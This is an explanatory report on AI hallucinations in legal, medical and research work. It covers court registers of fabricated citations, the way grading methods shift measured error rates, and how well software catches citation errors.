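The assistants did better in a smaller 2026 test. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge false claims. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the false premise. These results are consistent with the EBU's,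 since a chatbot can recognise a well-known falsehood and still get the details of an ordinary news story wrong.

### The register of court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public register of court decisions about hallucinated material. Demir reports that in October 2026 the register listed 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 cases (42% of the total), someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

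*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's register, includes cases in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The register includes cases in which the court only issued a warning, and it is not meant to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

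The register has grown quickly. It contained 116 cases on 25 May 2025, according to Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, and 1,455 a year later. Some of that growth may come from older cases that Charlotin found later. Even without this effect, a rising count cannot show that the error rate is rising, because the count depends on three things:

cases in the register = AI-assisted filings × share with a hallucination × share of those that reach the register

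Suppose that lawyers and litigants submit 100,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, that 2% contain a hallucination, and that 10% of those reach the register. The register gains 200 cases. The next year they submit 400,000 such filings, 1% contain a hallucination, and 20% of those reach the register. The register gains 800 cases that year, four times as many as the year before, even though the error rate has halved.

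These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that the first factor is growing. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* cites a law firm's finding that employment lawsuits by people without a lawyer rose by 49% in a year. Another firm found that federal housing discrimination suits by people without a lawyer rose by 69% over the first nine months of 2025. The article links the increase to tools such as ChatGPT. Professionals are using AI more too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year before.

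Nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted filings. One study used a commercial detector, Pangram, to estimate how many filings contain AI-written text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark cited for Pangram's accuracy did not include legal text. Even a perfect detector would miss filings whose writers used AI only for research.

The share of errors that reach Charlotin's register is also unknown. Lexis and Westlaw attach warnings to decisions that discuss hallucinated citations, so their counts can be compared with his. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives all three counts for early June 2026.

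| Source | US cases | Federal | State or territorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's register | 1,058 | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 889 | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 797 | 645 | 152 |

The counts are fairly close for federal courts, but the register has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. State court records are harder to collect because, unlike federal records, they are not all in one place. All three sources also have a larger gap, because they include only errors that someone noticed and a court then wrote about.

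A citation to a real case that does not support the argument is harder to detect than a citation to an invented one. Hicks also points to mistakes that look like ordinary legal writing, such as conceding a point the client did not need to give up. The register's 42% for unsupported citations is therefore a share of the errors that courts caught, and unsupported citations could make up a larger share of all errors.

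### Who files these papers and which tools they use

Of the register's 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers, according to a 12 October 2026 analysis of its data file by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

People without a lawyer are also the least able to detect an invented case. Liu and colleagues note from court decisions that they generally cannot use commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can make up citations. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) presents it as plausible, but not proven, that they may also describe their problem in everyday words or start from a mistaken idea of the law, which a model may then accept.

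Small firms account for most of the cases involving lawyers. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025), Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving 129 firms and public offices. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. This does not show that small firms make more errors per filing, because Pfefferkorn did not have figures for how many filings they submit or how often they use AI. But two of the firms had more than 1,000 lawyers, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* mentions hallucinations in filings by prominent firms as late as April 2026.

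Courts usually do not find out which tool produced the error. In Pfefferkorn's sample, the tool was named in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's AI tools in 6, Claude in 5, Copilot in 4, and Gemini and Lexis's tools in 3 each. Vaquill later counted 117 lawyer entries, out of 587, that included a named tool. About 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers.

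These numbers don't show which tools are most reliable, since a popular tool will appear more often even if it makes fewer errors. They do show that errors associated with specialist software reach the courts, as one would expect from the 17–33% hallucination rates in Magesh and colleagues' test. In *Farris*, a case before a federal appeals court in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw's owner. According to Vaquill, the court wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Demir describes a case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

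### What happened in individual cases

The first widely reported case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. Their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned these decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

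The case also shows how a hallucination can get into the sources people use to check for hallucinations. Castel attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as an example. Westlaw and Lexis loaded its full text into their databases, with links from its citations, according to UNC Law Library. They removed the text within days and replaced it with an image. Until then, a search for a phrase from *Varghese* could have found it in a trusted database, within a genuine court opinion.

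Penalties have varied widely since then. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the US entries involving lawyers. Some of these amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them, which the court called a cover-up.

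A penalty's size is a poor measure of how serious the hallucination was, because courts also consider how the lawyer behaved afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In June 2026 another appeals court ordered two lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. That court also said an early admission might have reduced the penalty.

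Invented citations can also harm other people. In 2023 a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented man's complaint and made him pay the other side's legal costs after he cited two invented cases. Pfefferkorn points out that some of the affected clients faced criminal charges or the loss of their parental rights. Opposing lawyers and courts have to spend time looking for cases that do not exist. Demir notes that the register includes judges' own orders, so even judges do not always catch the errors.

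### Fabricated references in papers and official reports

Published papers and reports have already been through review, so errors found in them show what reviewers can miss. Tests cannot show this because they end when the answer is graded.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It confirmed 100 fabricated references in 51 of the papers, TechCrunch reported in January 2026. AI probably produced these errors, and all 51 papers had passed peer review by machine learning specialists.

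Because the total number of papers is known, this record gives a rate: about 1.1% of papers contained fabricated references. This is probably a minimum, because it counts only references that GPTZero flagged and then confirmed as fake, and it would miss real papers cited for claims they do not contain. GPTZero benefits commercially from finding such errors, although anyone can check whether a reference exists. A fabricated reference shows that nobody opened that source before publication, but not that the paper's results are wrong.

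Similar errors have appeared in reports that governments paid for. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page review by the consulting firm Deloitte of an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The department had paid A$440,000 for the review. That October, the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had found up to 20 errors in it, including references to research that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

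Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. The revised version removed the false material and disclosed that a generative AI system had been used in writing it. The department said the recommendations had not changed. That may be right, but the references were meant to let readers judge the recommendations for themselves.

A month later *The Independent*, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported false citations in a Deloitte report on the Canadian province's health workforce. The province had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the report. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of the citations but not to write it.

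The two Deloitte reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many consultants' reports involve AI or how many of those someone has checked. Rudge noticed the first error in the Australian report because it credited a colleague with a book outside her field. A reader who did not know the colleague's work would have had to look the book up.

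## Why rates from different studies cannot be compared directly

Published hallucination rates include 1.47% of the sentences in notes from medical consultations and 80% of a model's chest X-ray reports. Such figures alone do not show that one tool, or one profession's tools, must be safer than another's. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) reviews the research on legal AI from inside the New York court system and concludes that the studies' methods differ too much for their results to be compared.

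Researchers can test how much the method of counting errors matters by applying different methods to the same system outputs. If the error rate changes a lot, a gap between two studies' rates may have little to do with the systems they tested.

### Six rates for the same answers

In August 2026, Das and colleagues published an analysis of eight legal RAG systems that allows this kind of recount. Each system combines one of two search methods (BM25 or the embedding search E5) with one of four models (GPT-4, GPT-5, Mixtral-8x7B or Llama3-8B). The questions come from ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark the same team describes in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the English text of the GDPR and the French text of Luxembourg's civil code. A legal expert with a doctorate then spent 55 hours reviewing the material. The benchmark contains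 149 questions on the GDPR and 168 on civil law.

The grading software is RAGChecker, from Ru, Qiu and colleagues' *RAGChecker* (2024). It splits each answer into claims and checks whether each claim follows from the reference answer, and whether it follows from any of the ten passages that the system retrieved. Its hallucination rate counts only claims that fail both checks:

hallucination rate = claims that follow from neither the reference answer nor any passage / all claims

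Other rules give very different results. The table shows the rates six of them give for the same 149 answers about the GDPR, all from E5 with GPT-5. Each of the first two rates is 100% minus a published score.

| What counts as an error | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The claim does not follow from the reference answer | Claims | 40.5% |
| The claim does not follow from any retrieved passage | Claims | 14.3% |
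| The claim follows from neither | Claims | 5.6% |
| The claim is contradicted | Claims | 1.5% |
| At least one claim follows from neither | Answers | 36.2% |
| At least one claim is contradicted | Answers | 5.3% |

A claim can be true and still be missing from the reference answer, so the 40.5% is not a rate of false statements. Most of the claims behind this figure follow from a retrieved passage. More than half of the 14.3% consists of correct claims that match the reference answer but are not grounded in the passages, so GPT-5 probably supplied them from its training.

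A vendor could advertise 1.5% and a critic could publish 40.5%, and both would be describing the same text.

### From claims to answers

The gap between claim-level and answer-level rates grows as answers get longer. On the GDPR questions, BM25 with GPT-5 averages 17.9 claims per answer and has a claim-level rate of 1.5% and an answer-level rate of 20.1%.

A simple formula connects the two rates. If a claim is hallucinated with probability p, it is sound with probability 1 − p. If errors occur independently, all n claims in an answer are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The answer contains at least one hallucination in all other cases:

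answer-level rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For BM25 with GPT-5 this is 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%, fairly close to the observed 20.1%. The table gives the same calculation for six of the systems on the GDPR questions.

| System | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate, predicted | Answer-level rate, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 30.9% |
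| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 29% | 20.1% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 42% | 36.2% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% |

The prediction for E5 with Llama3-8B is about 12 percentage points too high, mainly because the errors cluster in the same answers. The 149 answers contain 127 hallucinated claims. If these were spread at random, they would have affected about 90 answers, but they fell in only 72, and 34 of those contained two or more. Such clustering would occur if a bad passage or a misread question tended to cause several errors at once. A smaller part of the gap arises because answers vary in length, while the formula uses only the average length.

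Without assuming that errors are independent, we can only set limits on the answer-level rate. If every answer makes n claims, the rate is at least p, when all the errors fall in answers where every claim is wrong, and at most n × p, when no answer contains more than one error. For BM25 with GPT-5, the limits are 1.5% and 27%, too far apart to be of much use.

Whether hallucinations are counted per claim or per answer can also change which system looks better. With BM25 retrieval, GPT-4 has a lower claim-level rate than Mixtral-8x7B but a much higher answer-level rate, partly because it makes more claims per answer. A firm that checks every claim before using it may care more about the claim-level rate, while someone who relies on whole answers should care about the answer-level rate.

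Even a claim-level rate can be either the share of all claims that are hallucinated or the average of each answer's rate. Das and colleagues define theirs as the share of all claims, but their figures match those in the benchmark paper, which are averages across questions. Suppose one answer makes two claims, one of them hallucinated, and another makes 18 claims, all sound. The average rate is 25%, but only 5% of all the claims are hallucinated. For BM25 with GPT-5, the published counts of errors per answer add up to 51 hallucinated claims out of about 2,670, or 1.9% instead of 1.5%. With 1.9%, the formula predicts an answer-level rate of 29%, so this system's errors cluster too.

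### Unsupported and contradicted claims

E5 with GPT-5 had the second-highest answer-level hallucination rate of the eight systems on the GDPR, at 36.2%. When only contradicted claims count, its rate falls to 5.3%, the lowest of the eight. Most of its hallucinated claims therefore went beyond the texts without conflicting with them. Some may be true, but a lawyer would need to find another source for each one.

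The "strict" answer-level rate counts only contradicted claims, so it should never be higher than the looser rate, which also counts unsupported claims. Yet it is higher in 5 of the 16 combinations of system and legal text. For BM25 with GPT-5 on civil law, the strict rate is 16.6% and the looser rate is 8.3%.

The benchmark paper's results suggest a likely reason, although neither paper gives this explanation. The looser claim-level rates are identical to that paper's RAGChecker hallucination rates, which leave out any claim that follows from either the reference answer or a passage. Suppose the reference answer gives a deadline of 30 days, a retrieved passage about a different procedure gives 60, and the system answers 60. A strict count could include this claim because it contradicts the reference answer, but the looser count would leave it out because it follows from a passage.

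The strict rates are also the least reliable figures in the study, because the software is bad at recognising contradictions in legal text. The team tested it on claims that the legal expert had labelled. On the GDPR, it marked about 38 claims as contradicted, and the expert agreed with only one of them. It also missed six of the seven claims that the expert had marked as contradicted. On civil law, it was correct for 8 of the roughly 33 claims it marked. The test claims came from the reference answers, so few of them were contradicted, and this makes a high share of false alarms more likely. The software might do better on answers with more errors, but a strict rate of 5.3% still deserves little confidence.

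### The same systems on new questions

Das and colleagues also asked a legal expert to write 142 new questions, half on the GDPR and half on civil law, then tested six of the systems on them. The table gives the answer-level rates.

| System | GDPR, benchmark | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil law, benchmark | Civil law, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
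| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 29.5% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 25.4% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 48.3% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 33.8% |

The rate for BM25 with GPT-5 rose from 8.3% to 33.8% on civil law, far too large a change to be due to chance. The rate for E5 with GPT-4 fell from 20.1% to 4.2% on the GDPR. The questions did not become generally harder or easier, so readers have no overall shift to correct for.

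Das and colleagues conclude that the system rankings were consistent across the two sets, which is true only in broad terms. The systems with Llama3-8B did badly on both sets, but BM25 with GPT-5 went from the lowest rate on civil law to a tie for the second highest of the six on the other set. A buyer relying on the benchmark would have picked BM25 with GPT-5, whereas E5 with GPT-4 did best on the expert's questions.

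The new set contains far more false-premise questions. On the GDPR, they make up 26 of its 71 questions, compared with 8 of 149 in the benchmark. But this cannot explain the whole increase on civil law, because the rate for BM25 with GPT-5 also rose on general research questions, from 10.2% to 30.8%. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's questions from the legal text and may have reused the text's wording, which would help a keyword search such as BM25. But that should also have helped BM25 with GPT-4, whose rate on civil law fell when the expert's questions replaced the benchmark's, so the cause remains unclear.

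The choice of questions can also change the hallucination rate greatly within a single benchmark. The expert who reviewed ClaimRAG-LAW recorded who would be likely to ask each question. On civil law, BM25 with Llama3-8B hallucinated in 26.2% of its answers to questions typical of legal experts and 80.0% of its answers to those typical of ordinary citizens. A study could get almost any rate between these two by changing the proportion of each type.

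### Literal and lenient graders

The grader's instructions can affect the measured hallucination rate as much as the questions do. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a model write notes from transcripts of 100 medical consultations, then measured the notes' hallucination rate in three ways.

| Grader | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| LLM judge that accepts only what the transcript explicitly states | 35.2% |
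| LLM judge that also accepts reasonable clinical inferences | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

Many of the literal judge's objections were clearly mistaken. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and it rejected the drug name lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. A doctor would not call either a hallucination. The second judge was told to accept synonyms, standard phrases and diagnoses that fit the symptoms. It could also look up terms in medical databases, and it had to compare each claim with facts from the whole consultation. Because all of this changed at once, the two rates don't show how much of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% came from accepting inferences.

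The team works for Augnito, which sells software for clinical documentation and benefits if such notes appear accurate. Its lenient judge can also hide real errors. In the paper's sample consultation, a man has stomach pain after months of taking ibuprofen. The note includes advice to consider referring him to a specialist if his symptoms persist. The doctor never suggested this, but the lenient judge accepted it because it follows standard guidelines. The advice may be sensible, but a medical note also records what the doctor decided, and a colleague who read this one would think the doctor had planned for a referral.

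The judge also accepted the phrase "alert, in no acute distress", reasoning that the patient's vital signs were normal, although the transcript contains no vital signs. The same note turns "about fifteen years" of smoking into a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for a year, and the patient never said how much he smoked. At half a pack a day, the correct figure would be 7.5. The note therefore adds a fact, but the change resembles the rewording into medical language that a lenient grader is instructed to allow.

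Vachhani and colleagues argue that the lenient judge still catches genuine fabrications. Their examples are a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, neither of which appears in the sample note, so these examples are weak evidence of how the judge performs on real output. The judge's overall rate is close to the human annotators' rate, but the paper does not report agreement on individual claims. Out of 1,000 claims, the judge would flag 91 and the annotators 104, and these could be largely the same claims or completely different ones.

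A hospital that wants a faithful record of the conversation needs a stricter grading rule than one that wants a clinically sensible draft for the doctor to edit. But under different rules, a rate of 35.2% in one study and 9.1% in another could come from identical notes.

### How well judges and annotators agree

Comparing an LLM judge with people works only if the people are reliable. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), 18 annotators labelled sentences in RAG outputs. After two rounds of training, they were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. The long documents may have made the task unusually difficult.

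Annotators can also miss most of the errors. RAGTruth is a widely used collection of RAG outputs in which people have marked the hallucinated text. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two annotators in a later project independently reviewed 408 of the outputs, the number of marked stretches of text rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 2,675 outputs themselves and found 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as the original labels showed. They were not neutral, because they were building a hallucination detector, which scores better when the labels include more of the errors it flags. Still, the tenfold increase in the earlier review suggests that rates based on the original labels were much too low.

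LLM judges vary as well. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares several judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. Labels from Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, differed from the annotator's on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the set of summaries, while those from Llama-3.1-8B differed on up to 28.6%. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), a judge's verdicts on hallucination matched those of human experts for 88% of 60 responses.

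A judge can look more or less accurate depending on whose labels researchers compare it with. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three judges against two people who had labelled mostly separate sets of claims. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90–95% of claims and with the other on 80–90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstated claims more strictly. The two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims that both had labelled, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

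Ru and colleagues tested RAGChecker, the software behind the Luxembourg rates, on 280 pairs of answers. Two annotators judged which answer in each pair was more correct, and their judgments correlated at 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. RAGChecker's scores correlated with the annotators' judgments at 0.50. The annotators could see critiques of each answer written by GPT-4, which may have increased their agreement.

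Newer judges can do better. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers for faithfulness to their sources. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and at 0.83 with those of a GPT-5.1 judge. But the paper also ranked 12 RAG configurations twice, first by the judge's scores and then by having language models choose between pairs of answers, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.36. With only 12 configurations, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect two grading methods to pick the same winner.

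Agreement of around 90% sounds high, but it can be too low to measure a small error rate. Let t be the true share of hallucinated claims, s the share of these that a grader catches, and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. Then:

measured rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of sound claims. If the true rate is 2%, the measured rate is 11.6%, mostly from false alarms. Doubling the true rate to 4% raises the measured rate only to 13.2%. A second grader that catches the same share of hallucinations but wrongly flags only 2% of sound claims would measure 3.8% and 5.5% for the same two true rates. Switching graders would therefore change the measured rate far more than doubling the system's actual errors.

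Researchers can correct for this by rearranging the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

This requires good estimates of s and f from outputs like those in the study. A single agreement figure is not enough, because if 2% of claims are hallucinated, a judge that never flags anything will agree with a perfect grader 98% of the time.

### Comparing law with medicine and finance

Dahl and colleagues' rates of 58–82% for legal queries cannot be compared directly with the 1.47% for GPT-4's consultation notes. The legal study asked models to recall case law without documents and calculated the rate per answer, while the medical study supplied the full transcript and calculated the rate per sentence.

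The medical figure also depends heavily on the study. Vachhani and colleagues examined the same kind of task, writing notes from consultations, and found rates 6 to 24 times as high.

A better comparison uses the same measure in each field. Ru and colleagues calculated RAGChecker's claim-level rate for ten sets of non-legal questions on subjects including biomedicine, finance, technology and novels. The Luxembourg team used the same measure, the same two search methods and three similar models.

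| System | Average of ten non-legal collections | GDPR | Civil law |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 8.7% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.2% | 3.4% | 16.4% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 4.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 9.8% | 4.6% | 17.9% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 6.6% | 9.5% | 11.2% |

The average rate across the six systems is 6.8% for the non-legal questions and 7.1% for the legal ones. This gap of 0.3 percentage points is much smaller than the spread within law, where rates run from 2.9% to 17.9%. With GPT-4, both legal texts have lower rates than the non-legal average. With Llama3-8B, the rate for civil law is much higher, while the rate for the GDPR is lower with one search method and higher with the other.

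Even this comparison involves differences other than the field. The non-legal systems searched more than a million documents, while each legal system searched a single law. The two teams also used different versions of some models. The non-legal figures combine ten collections, so they do not show how law compares with medicine or finance alone. These differences could hide a real gap between the fields or create part of the measured one.

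Answer-level rates overlap just as much. In law, they range from 4.2% for E5 with GPT-4 on the expert's GDPR questions to 82% for a general-purpose model without retrieval. In medicine, they range from 0% for a cancer chatbot that used a curated website to 80% for the X-ray reports. In finance, one small model invented an amount of money in 5.4% of its summaries before extra training and 90.8% after. Rates within a single field can therefore vary across most of the range from 0% to 100%, depending on the system, documents and task.

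The evidence shows neither that law has higher hallucination rates than medicine or finance nor that the three fields are equally risky.

### What a study needs to report

Comparisons within one study are more reliable, although a grader may still favour one system's style. To compare rates across studies, readers need to know whether the methods match.

Williams recommends that evaluators report the tool version, task type, input size, document type and jurisdiction with every result, and repeat their tests when a tool or the law changes. Publishing the outputs would help even more, because other researchers could then grade them again under a different rule. Das and colleagues calculated new rates this way, using answers collected for the benchmark without running the systems again.

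The table lists what a study needs to report for its rate to be comparable with others, with an example of why each item matters.

| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System | Product or model version, search method, settings and test date | With GPT-5 on the GDPR, changing the search method from BM25 to E5 raised the answer-level rate from 20.1% to 36.2% |
| Documents | Subject, language, length, jurisdiction and size of the collection | BM25 with Llama3-8B had a claim-level rate of 4.6% on the GDPR and 17.9% on civil law |
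| Questions | Who wrote them, how many there are of each type, and whether the researchers made them hard on purpose | New questions raised one system's rate from 8.3% to 33.8% |
| Unit | Claim-level and answer-level rates, claims per answer, errors in each answer and the method of averaging | The same answers had rates of 1.5%, 1.9% and 20.1% |
| Definition | Separate rates for unsupported and contradicted claims | Counting only contradicted claims cut one rate from 36.2% to 5.3% |
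| Reference | The text used for comparison, and any known errors in the answer key | The same claims had error rates of 40.5% against the reference answers and 14.3% against the passages |
| Denominator | The number of refusals, and which answers the rate leaves out | A system can lower its rate by declining hard questions, and the AA-Omniscience rate leaves out correct answers |
| Grader | Instructions, the share of hallucinations caught and the share of sound claims wrongly flagged | Two LLM judges gave the same notes rates of 35.2% and 9.1% |
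| Harm | The severity of the errors, and a separate count of omissions | Two summaries can have the same rate when only one contains a dangerous dose |
| Uncertainty | The number of questions, a confidence interval and the results of repeated runs | With 149 questions, a rate of 20.1% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way |

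## Verification controls and how many errors they catch

A published hallucination rate is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct, so someone has to check that answer. A verification control is a check, by a person or software, that an output must pass before anyone relies on it. Software can usually confirm that a source exists, but it is less reliable at judging whether the source supports a claim and can seldom tell what an answer has left out. People can judge both, but they are slow and also miss errors.

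### Which check finds which error

For AI-written legal work, Hicks recommends a citation lookup to find invented cases and careful reading to find real cases that don't support the point they are cited for. A citator, a service that tracks later decisions, identifies cases that have been overturned. Finding a weak argument requires a lawyer who knows the client. The table below applies the same approach to other professions.

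| Question | Check | What software can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in a database | Nearly everything, if the database is complete |
| Does the quotation or figure match the source? | Compare it with the source's text | Nearly everything, if the full text is available |
| Does the source support the claim? | Read the passage in context | It can flag likely problems, but a person has to judge |
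| Is the source current, and does it apply here? | Use a citator, or look for a newer edition or an amendment | It can find later documents, but a person has to judge whether they matter |
| Is anything important missing? | Repeat the search, or go through the whole record | Very little, unless the record is fixed and complete |

CourtListener's free lookup tool checks a citation against more than 18 million others. A match shows only that the case exists and where to read it. The tool may also miss a real case, because free collections have gaps. Citators come with paid subscriptions, although the non-profit that runs CourtListener is building a free one.

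Software can also check arithmetic, such as a growth rate, but a person may have to decide which earlier figure to compare with. Automated checking is most complete for mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, where a program can check every step with little computation.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find. Williams points out that an output doesn't show what it leaves out, so the only way to find a missing authority is to redo the research. A New York judge said a major problem with AI-generated filings is that they fail to follow controlling decisions by the state's appeals courts. A filing can have this problem even if every citation in it is real and accurate.

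Omissions are easier to look for when the output summarises a single document. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial. A language model lists the key facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers. The software then compares a summary with this list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. It also checks the summary's citations, and the lawyer decides what to change. In one example, the summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million, but the cited lines give only the amount, so the software marks the citation as insufficient.

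The prototype cannot reveal a fact that the model left off its list. The team set it up with nine transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines, but did not test it with lawyers or measure how many errors it finds. Nextpoint, a company that employs one of the researchers, supported the work with a gift.

### How well software checks legal citations

Liu and colleagues, who found that newer ChatGPT models still invent citations, also built a benchmark for software that detects citation errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use, and planted errors in half of them. They then added their 300 hand-checked, model-written case summaries. The benchmark has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error.

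The planted errors are of five types: a case that does not exist, a name and reference that belong to different cases, a wrong page number, a quotation with one or two words changed, and a misstated holding. The tests used 390 of the 1,300 items. In the main setup, a model could search legal databases and the web and take up to 30 steps per excerpt. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, used its own software with similar tools.

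| Checker | Share of errors found (recall) | Share of flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with search | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but most of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code's flags were much more reliable, but it missed more than a third of the errors. A lawyer who trusted every citation that either checker passed would let some bad ones through.

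The paper does not give a false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound citations that a checker wrongly flags, but one can estimate it:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 / precision − 1) × (citations with errors / sound citations)

This gives about 40% for GPT-5 and 6% for Claude Code. These estimates are only rough because they assume that each flag concerns a different citation and that the 390 test items have the same mix of errors as the whole benchmark.

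False alarms matter more in practice than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations contain an error. At these rates, if a firm checked 1,000 citations and 20 were wrong, GPT-5 would find 17 of the errors and raise about 390 false alarms. Claude Code would find about 13 and raise about 63 false alarms, so only one flag in six would be right. Checking the 76 flagged citations would still be far quicker than checking all 1,000, but it would miss about seven errors.

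Performance also depends on the type of error. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. All the models except the small Qwen3-8B found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names.

Some of these failures come from gaps in the data that a person without a commercial subscription also faces. Many page numbers are available only through Westlaw and Lexis, and 19.9% of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The test items also include 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged fewer, 25.0%, often because it looked for the case elsewhere before deciding.

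GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the test items, even though the excerpts had a median of only two citations. The longest brief the team collected has more than 1,000 citations. Liu and colleagues expect checking to be harder in real filings than in their benchmark. But the software found more than ten genuine mistakes by the original lawyers, so a few of its apparent false alarms may have been real errors.

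### Software that abstains or asks for a second opinion

A system can also catch an error before the user sees it by declining to answer when it lacks support. This works only if the system detects that the right source is missing, and Demir found that most models do not.

Demir used 5,314 test passages from CaseHOLD, a dataset built from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings the court gave for it. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was a sixth option, that none of the holdings applied. Six general-purpose language models still chose a holding in 38–86% of these passages.

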